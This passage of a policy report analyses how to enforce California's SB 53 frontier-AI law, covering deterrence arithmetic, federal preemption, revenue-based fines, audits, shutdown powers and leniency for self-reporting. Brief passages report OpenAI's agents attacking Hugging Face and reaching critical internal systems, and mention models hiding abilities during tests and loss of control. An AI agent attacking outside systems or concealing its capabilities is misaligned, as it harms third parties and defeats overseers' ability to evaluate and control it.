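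If the regulator can reach only one team, the exempt team does best at a safety level of about 0.69 and wins about 61% of the time. The chance of disaster is about 27%. The regulated team's expected payoff is 0.31, which is less than it would get if the rule covered both teams but more than the 0.25 it would get with no rule. The exempt team is fairly careful because a disaster would ruin it too and because a slower rival puts less pressure on it.

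A real developer may have less to fear than *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes. In that paper, the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety, but if a real developer's model helps a criminal shut down a hospital, patients bear most of the harm. The less of the harm a developer expects to bear, the more its behaviour depends on profits and penalties.

### How a penalty changes the best reply

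The two-firm example from the start of the report leaves out disasters and counts only profits. The next table adds an expected penalty of $45 million for skipping safety tests. Each cell gives firm A's profit, then firm B's, in millions of dollars.

| Choices | No law | Law binds both | Law binds only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| A tests, B skips | 50, 140 | 50, 95 | 50, 140 |
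| A skips, B tests | 140, 50 | 95, 50 | 95, 50 |
| Both skip | 70, 70 | 25, 25 | 25, 70 |
| Result | Both skip | Both test | A tests, B skips |

If the law binds both firms, each does better by testing, whether or not the other tests. If it binds only A, A is $20 million worse off than it would be with no law. A then has a reason to lobby against the law or to promise less testing in its next framework.

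These figures may understate the pressure on A. They assume that skipping testing gains a firm $40 million when its rival tests but only $20 million when its rival skips, so a firm has less reason to skip when its rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

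Suppose a firm that tests while its rival doesn't would fall so far behind that it earned only $10 million instead of $50 million. If A's rival is exempt and skips testing, A would now skip it too and accept the penalty, because $25 million is better than $10 million. The law would cost A money without making either firm safer.

Even if the law bound both firms, each one's choice would now depend on what it expected the other to do. If B tests, A earns $100 million by testing and $95 million by skipping. If B skips, A earns $10 million by testing and $25 million by skipping. A should therefore test only if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to test. An expected penalty above $60 million would make testing the better choice whatever B did, but at $45 million, uncertainty about a rival's duties can be enough to make a firm skip.

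*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a competitor that understood its own interests would not race, because racing raises catastrophic risks and provokes opponents to race, and because people may overestimate the prize. The argument is strongest for the most dangerous systems and weaker for skipping a single test that would probably have found nothing.

### Which developers the laws reach

SB 53 clearly covers the largest American developers. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little falls below the revenue threshold, however much computing power it buys. It therefore needs no framework and faces no fine under SB 53's penalty section.

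The revenue test also lags behind fast growth because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as a large frontier developer until January 2028. A small laboratory owned by a large company does not benefit from this delay, since the law counts the revenue of affiliates.

Some capable models fall below the computing threshold. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer models generally use more, but developers often keep the total secret, so a state may not know which developers have exceeded the threshold.

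SB 53 has no exemption for foreign developers. But a California court needs jurisdiction over the developer, which it generally has if the developer deliberately does business in the state and the case arises from that business. A Chinese developer that sells subscriptions to Californians would probably meet both conditions. Collecting the fine would be harder. Courts in one country generally refuse to enforce another's penalties, so a company with no American assets or customers to lose could ignore the judgment.

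Developers that release their models' weights for download are even harder to reach. SB 53 doesn't exempt them, but people in California can run a downloaded model on their own computers without paying the developer or dealing with it again. A foreign company could argue that posting a file for the whole world is not doing business in California. SB 53's duties don't apply to an American company that only hosts the model, because the host didn't train it.

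Chinese developers face rules at home. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes regulations that require many public-facing AI services to register and pass a security assessment before release. California requires no such approval. But the Chinese rules mainly cover the content that models produce and ordinary security problems, rather than catastrophic risks.

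Seventeen leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues want China to make frontier safety policies compulsory, much as California has. Until it does, an American developer can't assume a Chinese rival has to keep such a policy.

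SB 53 would still apply to an American developer that moved its head office from California to Texas but kept selling to Californians. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns half of it in the United States, and California's share of that matches its 12% share of the population. The developer would lose about $3 billion a year in sales by leaving the California market, and more than $5 billion by leaving New York and Illinois as well. A company is very unlikely to give that up to avoid fines of $1 million and having to produce documents that it mostly writes already.

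The modest cost of complying helps keep large companies within the law's reach. A foreign developer that gives its weights away and earns almost nothing in California has much less reason to stay in that market. Its licence could bar Californians from using the model, though the developer would have trouble stopping them.

### Why an executive order can't repeal a state law

In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. His executive order that December told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws that conflict with federal policy and refer them to a new AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department. The review was due by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

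The order can't displace SB 53 by itself. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but only Congress can pass federal statutes. An executive order tells federal officials how to use powers they already have. It can direct lawyers to sue a state, or an agency to write a rule, but the lawyers need a legal claim and the agency needs authority from Congress. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that preempting the state AI laws would generally take an act of Congress.

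The Justice Department has gone to court against one state, Colorado. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's AI Act, the only state AI law named in Trump's order, and the department moved to join the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the motion as apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

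The Justice Department's argument against the Colorado AI Act would be hard to use against SB 53. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that the department relies on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and says the Colorado law "compels discrimination". That law regulates discrimination by AI systems, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with catastrophic risk. As of early December 2026, no Justice Department suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act was publicly known.

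A state may still weaken its law under pressure. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Colorado lawmakers advanced a narrower version of their act that relies more on disclosure. The lawsuit was not the only cause, because Colorado officials had doubts about the law from the start, and the governor expressed reservations when he signed it.

Private lawsuits may be a greater threat to SB 53. According to Jenner & Block, xAI has also challenged AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal district court refused to suspend the law during the case, and xAI appealed. If the appeals court decided that forcing companies to publish such information violates their freedom of speech, a developer could make the same argument against the frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires.

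Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* expects states to argue that safety and transparency laws regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally, a defense that has often succeeded. Opponents can also claim that state AI laws burden trade between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law on pork sales, even though most of the farms the law affected were in other states.

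### Where Congress stands

Congress can preempt the state laws but had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. House Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*), but that attempt also failed.

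In 2026 the proposals began to offer federal duties in exchange for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would preempt certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These include laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, such as AB 2013, according to an explanation from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

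DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it would leave the Illinois law in place. The Institute for Law & AI calls the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but opposes passing it as written. It wants Congress to preempt fewer state laws and give federal officials stronger powers.

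On 23 July Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. The bill aims to set uniform national standards rather than leave a patchwork of state rules. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September House committees had approved eleven AI bills, including one with these kinds of duties, but none had reached the House floor.

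Meanwhile, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stricter bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge such a decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. But by mid-September the senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

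Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will expire, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control, but think the change could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could veto a bill he considered too strict, so preemption will probably still need a compromise between the parties, as Jung concluded.

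Preemption would not necessarily weaken developers' duties. The FRONTIER Act's audits and the Senate's power to block a release both go further than SB 53. Congress can also pressure foreign developers through trade restrictions, which states can't impose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that follow industry practice have become law. It suggests that the states' experience could guide Congress. Developers would lose a duty outright only if Congress preempted it without enacting a replacement, or gave the replacement to an agency that didn't enforce it.

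The White House wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. But it would preserve states' general laws against fraud and for consumer protection. A federal act like this could end SB 53's framework duty but leave California free to pursue much of its case against OpenAI, because that case relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. OpenAI would probably argue that the state was using those older laws to regulate AI development indirectly.

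### When a federal report satisfies California

SB 53 already allows federal rules to replace its incident-reporting duty, even if Congress does not preempt the law. The Office of Emergency Services may approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal standard, and meeting that standard satisfies California's reporting duty.

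A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it has violated SB 53, so the California attorney general can still seek a fine. This could make federal guidance enforceable even if it has no penalty of its own. But the federal standard doesn't have to require a report to California, so state officials might learn less about incidents than they do now. Developers can substitute the federal standard only for incident reporting, and they would still have to publish and follow their frameworks.

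### How expected repeal weakens the law today

A state law can deter developers less if they think Congress may preempt it. If the firms see a 25% chance that Congress will preempt the law and end pending cases before a court can rule, the $45 million expected penalty in the payoff table falls to about $34 million. That is less than the $40 million a firm gains by skipping tests while its rival runs them, so a firm that expects its rival to test does better by skipping. The law can then no longer get both firms to test, even though it is still in force.

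Slow courts make this worse. If a case takes six years and the law has a 10% chance of disappearing each year, the law has a 53% chance of still being in force at judgment, and the expected penalty falls to about $24 million. Congress could prevent much of this by letting states finish cases over breaches that happened before preemption, because a developer could then no longer expect to escape the penalty through repeal.

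Even the three-year limit in the June draft would matter, because companies release several generations of models in that time. A developer that expected the state duties to lapse in 2027 would have little reason to sign a long contract with outside testers now. It would also expect its rivals to cut back once they could, and might cut back early to avoid falling behind. But a developer that expected a stricter federal law in 2027 would have reason to pay for staff and tests now, since they would help it comply later.

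### Why companies may prefer a law to a pact

Developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing to run the same tests or slow down together, but antitrust law makes such agreements risky. The federal Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could see a joint delay as an agreement to withhold better products from customers.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim is unproven, and matching public statements don't by themselves prove a deal. But the suit gave the leading companies a reason to be careful about negotiating a pact on the pace of development,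 as Wiener, Bores and Didech had asked them to do two weeks earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the federal government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions.

A law avoids much of this risk. Companies may generally lobby for one together without breaking antitrust law, and each can then obey it without a deal with its rivals. The attorney general enforces it, so the companies don't have to police one another. But SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and timetable. Companies that wanted a common three-month testing period would still have to persuade legislators to require it, or agree on it among themselves and risk another lawsuit.

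## Whether tougher enforcement would improve safety or encourage concealment

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Governor Newsom and the man elected to succeed him had all called for a stricter law than SB 53. A stricter law could make breaches less profitable. But it could also give developers more reason to hide mistakes or avoid looking for them, and it could cost small companies more than they can afford.

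### What the 2026 proposals would change

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development.

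OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past "a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. It would probably not cover the episode in which OpenAI's agents reached critical systems inside the company, because OpenAI was the only victim.

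Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, giving the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to study four further requirements for large developers. Developers would have to host independent verifiers in their laboratories, have their frameworks and reports verified, build a "kill switch" into frontier models, and report a range of loss-of-control incidents. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a kill switch requirement (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

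The agency's report came out on 18 November. The table lists the report's main recommendations, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), alongside the weaknesses they address.

| Weakness in SB 53 | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Each developer sets its own safety standards | The state sets baseline standards for all AI companies |
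| Nobody outside the company has to check its tests | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Few incidents are reportable | Developers report more kinds of incident |
| The state can't stop a dangerous model | Developers prepare verified shutdown plans, and the state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Developers may use AI to build more powerful AI without limit | The state can cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input |

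None of the four new measures the governor's office highlighted was a larger fine. Most of the recommendations would create new duties or make a breach easier to detect, which raises p, the chance of having to pay, in the deterrence formula. But even if verifiers raised p from 30% to 90%, the state would still need to prove 112 violations at $1 million each for the expected penalty to outweigh a gain of $100 million.

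These recommendations need new legislation. In September neither candidate for governor had committed to firm policies on AI safety, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning, Xavier Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to act in January. His statement lists robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". It appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions.

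Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any bill passed. He also wanted the legislature to act in a special session, which would make new laws take effect sooner. In *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, Wolffe (2026) thought Becerra would more likely have to call that session. On 7 December lawmakers introduced a package of bills on safety standards, human oversight, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

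### Fines tied to revenue

A fine based on revenue would deter a rich company without requiring a court to count hundreds of violations. If a developer earns $100 million by skipping a week of tests and has a 30% chance of being fined, the fine must exceed $333 million to deter it. That is about 0.67% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

For a company with revenue of $500 million, 0.67% is $3.3 million. That is enough if its gain from skipping the tests is also about a hundredth of the larger company's. But a start-up about to raise billions from investors may gain far more from an early release than its sales suggest. SB 1047 avoided this problem by tying its fines to the cost of training the model. Legislators could also base fines on a company's spending on AI research. According to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, the November report recommends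 that heavy spending of this kind should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

Even a fine set as a percentage of sales deters little if the state can't prove the breach. If the framework is vague and the chance of having to pay is 3%, the fine would have to exceed $3.3 billion to outweigh a $100 million gain. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion for the company with $50 billion in sales, and at a 3% chance its expected cost would be only $45 million.

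Revenue-based fines would add little to the state's routine work, since it already needs revenue figures to decide which companies SB 53 covers, but court cases would be harder. A company facing a $1.5 billion penalty would spend more on its defence than one facing $1 million, and could argue that a fine based on worldwide sales is excessive for breaking a duty in one state. A judge could set a lower percentage for a less serious breach, though this would make the penalty harder to predict.

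### Independent audits

An auditor with access to a developer's test records could notice a missing test without an employee having to risk their job. But the yearly audit in Illinois may find the missing test months after the developer has released the model and profited from it. A verifier working inside the laboratory could find the omission before release, so the developer might never gain from the breach.

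Anthropic now supports mandatory checks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a June essay in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that authorities should block models that fail high safety standards. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, an evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, question its staff and publish any disagreement with the report's conclusions.

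California has taken a smaller step. Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety. The scheme is voluntary, as the title of Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* indicates. Under the version before the Assembly in July, a company would also not be liable solely for missing one of the new safety standards. Because careless developers can decline to be assessed, the scheme does little yet to reassure developers about one another's safety practices.

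A mandatory scheme would need verifiers that the state has not yet approved. Newsom's September order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the rules for applying. If the legislature required verification in January, the duty could begin before enough organisations had qualified. A 2025 draft of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement because of the same concern, to give what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "nascent industry" time to grow. Ziosi and colleagues also say the state must strengthen its evaluation system.

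The main objection to audits is that auditors may tell a developer what it wants to hear if it chooses and pays them. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this concern. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

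California could copy the random assignment and central payment. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who praised the November report, noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Repeating an auditor's work would be harder, because measuring smoke from a chimney is much simpler than judging whether a model was hiding its abilities during a test. Auditors also need something definite to check, so audits will work better if the state sets standards.

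All this would take staff. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers on costs, examined a proposed ballot measure to create an AI commission. The office expected the state to need technical experts, investigators and people to certify evaluators, and the courts and the Department of Justice to need more money.

### Power to halt a model

Halting sales can take away what a developer gains by skipping a test. Suppose again that releasing a model a week early is worth $100 million. If the state has a 30% chance of catching the developer and can then stop sales for four weeks, costing the developer $100 million a week, the expected loss is $120 million. That is more than the gain, so the developer does better by running the test. The state has to prove only one violation to impose the halt.

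An emergency shutdown power might not deter developers from skipping tests they had promised to run, because the state would use it when a model was already dangerous, and a skipped test usually causes no visible emergency. To deter skipped tests, the state would need the power to keep a model off the market until the developer had done what it promised. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project says the November report also recommends letting the state order corrective action, which might include such a delay.

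A shutdown order also works only if the developer can carry it out. A 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers only to disclose whether they had that ability, according to the Assembly committee. Newsom's September order calls for a shutdown switch that an independent verifier tests regularly. But a developer can't switch off copies of a model that others have downloaded or stolen.

Officials might have only hours to decide whether to order a shutdown, so they would need experts on call and direct access to the developer's data. Even then, they could fail to order a necessary shutdown, or order one over a false alarm and cut off service to hospitals, businesses and schools that rely on the model. The law could limit the damage from a mistaken shutdown by giving the developer a quick hearing afterward and ending the order automatically unless a judge extends it.

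Opponents also fear that a halt would let a rival outside the law's reach, such as a Chinese company, take the lead. President Trump wants to speed up AI development because of competition with China, and Kuang reports that he called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". The objection is fairly weak against a halt that punishes a breach, because a developer can avoid the halt by keeping its promises. A four-week halt would also give a foreign rival the lead only if it was less than four weeks behind.

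The objection is much stronger against a general limit on recursive self-improvement, which would slow careful developers as well as careless ones. If AI systems that design their successors make research much faster, a rival not bound by the limit could overtake them during a long moratorium. Supporters of a limit can reply that a country doesn't benefit from being first to build a system it can't control. In September several industry leaders endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, so some developers would apparently accept a limit that also bound their rivals. But California can't impose such a limit on a foreign company beyond the reach of its courts.

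Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents his bill as a way to keep safety in step with rapidly growing AI capabilities. If a limit on development rises as developers show that their safeguards work, a careful company would lose less time than under a fixed moratorium. The state would have to judge those safeguards before each increase.

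### Personal liability for executives

A fine on a company may hardly affect the person who decides to skip a test. Suppose an executive owns 1% of a developer, and skipping a test earns the developer $100 million. The executive's share of that gain is $1 million. The executive's share of a $1 million fine is $10,000, and if the chance of having to pay it is 30%, the executive's expected cost is $3,000.

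A personal penalty of more than $3.3 million would outweigh that gain at the same 30% chance. But the company might pay the fine for the executive, or buy insurance against it, unless the law prohibited both. Prison or a ban on running an AI company would be harder to shift to the company or an insurer.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers a model from financial law. It requires the heads of companies listed on American stock markets to certify their financial reports personally, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years. A similar AI law could require the chief executive to certify before each release that the company had run every test it had promised in its framework. The risk of prison would probably lead executives to check the test results before certifying.

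To prove what one person knew, the state would have to search emails and question colleagues, and a criminal case would require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Such a law might also encourage executives to avoid bad news, because a chief executive who never asks about a missing test can truthfully deny knowing about it.

Food and drug law deals with this problem by punishing managers who had the power to prevent a violation and failed to use it. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a large supermarket chain, over rats in a warehouse, although he had left the cleaning to others. His fine was $250. Under a similar rule, a chief executive could not escape liability by leaving safety tests to a subordinate. The rule would need to apply to top executives, because if only the head of safety risked prison, good candidates might refuse the job.

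The measures that Newsom's office highlighted do not include personal liability. Florida's lawsuit against Sam Altman is a test of it under older laws.

### Would heavier penalties lead developers to hide problems?

SB 53 already gives developers a reason not to look for incidents, and heavier penalties could strengthen that reason. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 that a larger fine may lead a company to monitor itself less if its monitoring raises the chance that the state will punish it. An AI developer could run fewer tests, keep fewer logs, or have its lawyers control what safety researchers write down.

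The usual remedy is a lower penalty for companies that come forward. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the economics in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Offenders will report themselves if doing so costs no more than the penalty they expect from staying silent. The reduced penalty must still be larger than the gain, or companies could break the rule, confess and keep a profit. Using R for the reduced penalty, and leaving out other losses, both conditions hold when

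G < R < p × F

Suppose the gain G from a breach is $100 million, the full fine F is $400 million and the chance p of having to pay it is 30%. Silence then has an expected cost of $120 million. If the state sets the fine R for a developer that confesses at $110 million, confessing is cheaper than silence and the breach still loses money. If every exposed breach, confessed or not, also costs the developer $20 million in lost customers, R must be below $106 million for confession to remain cheaper.

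SB 53's cap is too low for such a discount to work on a serious breach. A developer that conceals a single violation carrying the maximum penalty can expect to pay $300,000 on average, so the reduced penalty for confessing would have to be smaller than that. A developer could then skip a test, gain $100 million, confess and keep almost all of the money. Under the present cap, leniency could work only for duties that cost little to meet, such as publishing a document on time. California would need larger fines before leniency could work for serious breaches.

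Since the 1970s, American pilots who accidentally break a flight rule have been able to report it to NASA, which removes their names before analysing the reports. If a pilot files within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally imposes no fine or suspension, even if it learns of the violation in another way and finds the pilot at fault. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents don't qualify. NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will admit mistakes when doing so protects them from punishment, but the number of reports can't show how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

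The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine. If it meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance, the agency cuts that part by 75%. The larger reduction gives companies a reason to look for violations as well as report them. The agency can still take back whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, and it doesn't offer these reductions for repeat violations or those that caused serious harm.

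Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under this policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. These companies volunteered, so they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The 2008 study suggests that leniency works best when companies already fear being caught, and AI developers have much less reason to fear an inspection than chemical plants do.

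California could apply the same distinctions to AI. An outside evaluator accidentally left Anthropic's test models connected to the internet. A developer that promptly reported a mistake like that would deserve leniency. A developer that skipped a test to beat a rival would deserve less, but it should still pay a smaller penalty if it confessed than if the state had to find out. SB 53 doesn't mention prompt disclosure, so a developer can't count on a reduced penalty in either case today.

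The Environmental Protection Agency doesn't reduce penalties for violations that a company discovers through monitoring the law already requires. If California required monitoring during training, as OpenAI proposed, and copied this rule, developers would get no reduction for most of the incidents the monitoring revealed. It would make more sense to reduce those penalties and heavily fine developers that fail to monitor.

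### Would stricter rules protect the largest companies?

OpenAI's August request made some observers suspicious. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the technology executive Darren Kimura, who said that large companies might already have the systems and money to absorb new costs while their competitors might not. OpenAI said that stronger safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Because it had already taken on this expense and delay after the attack, it had a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same.

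A safety programme that costs $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $500 million. If rules that require such programmes drive out smaller developers, the remaining ones face less competition and can charge more.

However, OpenAI's motive doesn't settle whether its proposal is good. If competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage, a company that has become more careful should want its rivals to do the same, whether it cares about safety or only about profits. OpenAI's narrow definition of an incident is more telling. The proposal would impose new costs on every covered developer but exclude failures that harm nobody outside the company, including at least one of OpenAI's own.

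Legislators can limit the advantage for large companies most simply by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does for its main duties. Some well-funded start-ups would lose that exemption if the state counted research spending when measuring a developer's size, as the November report suggests. The state could instead charge developers for audits in proportion to their revenue. If the smaller company also paid 0.1% of its revenue towards the $50 million programme, it would pay $500,000, and the larger companies or the taxpayer would have to cover the rest.
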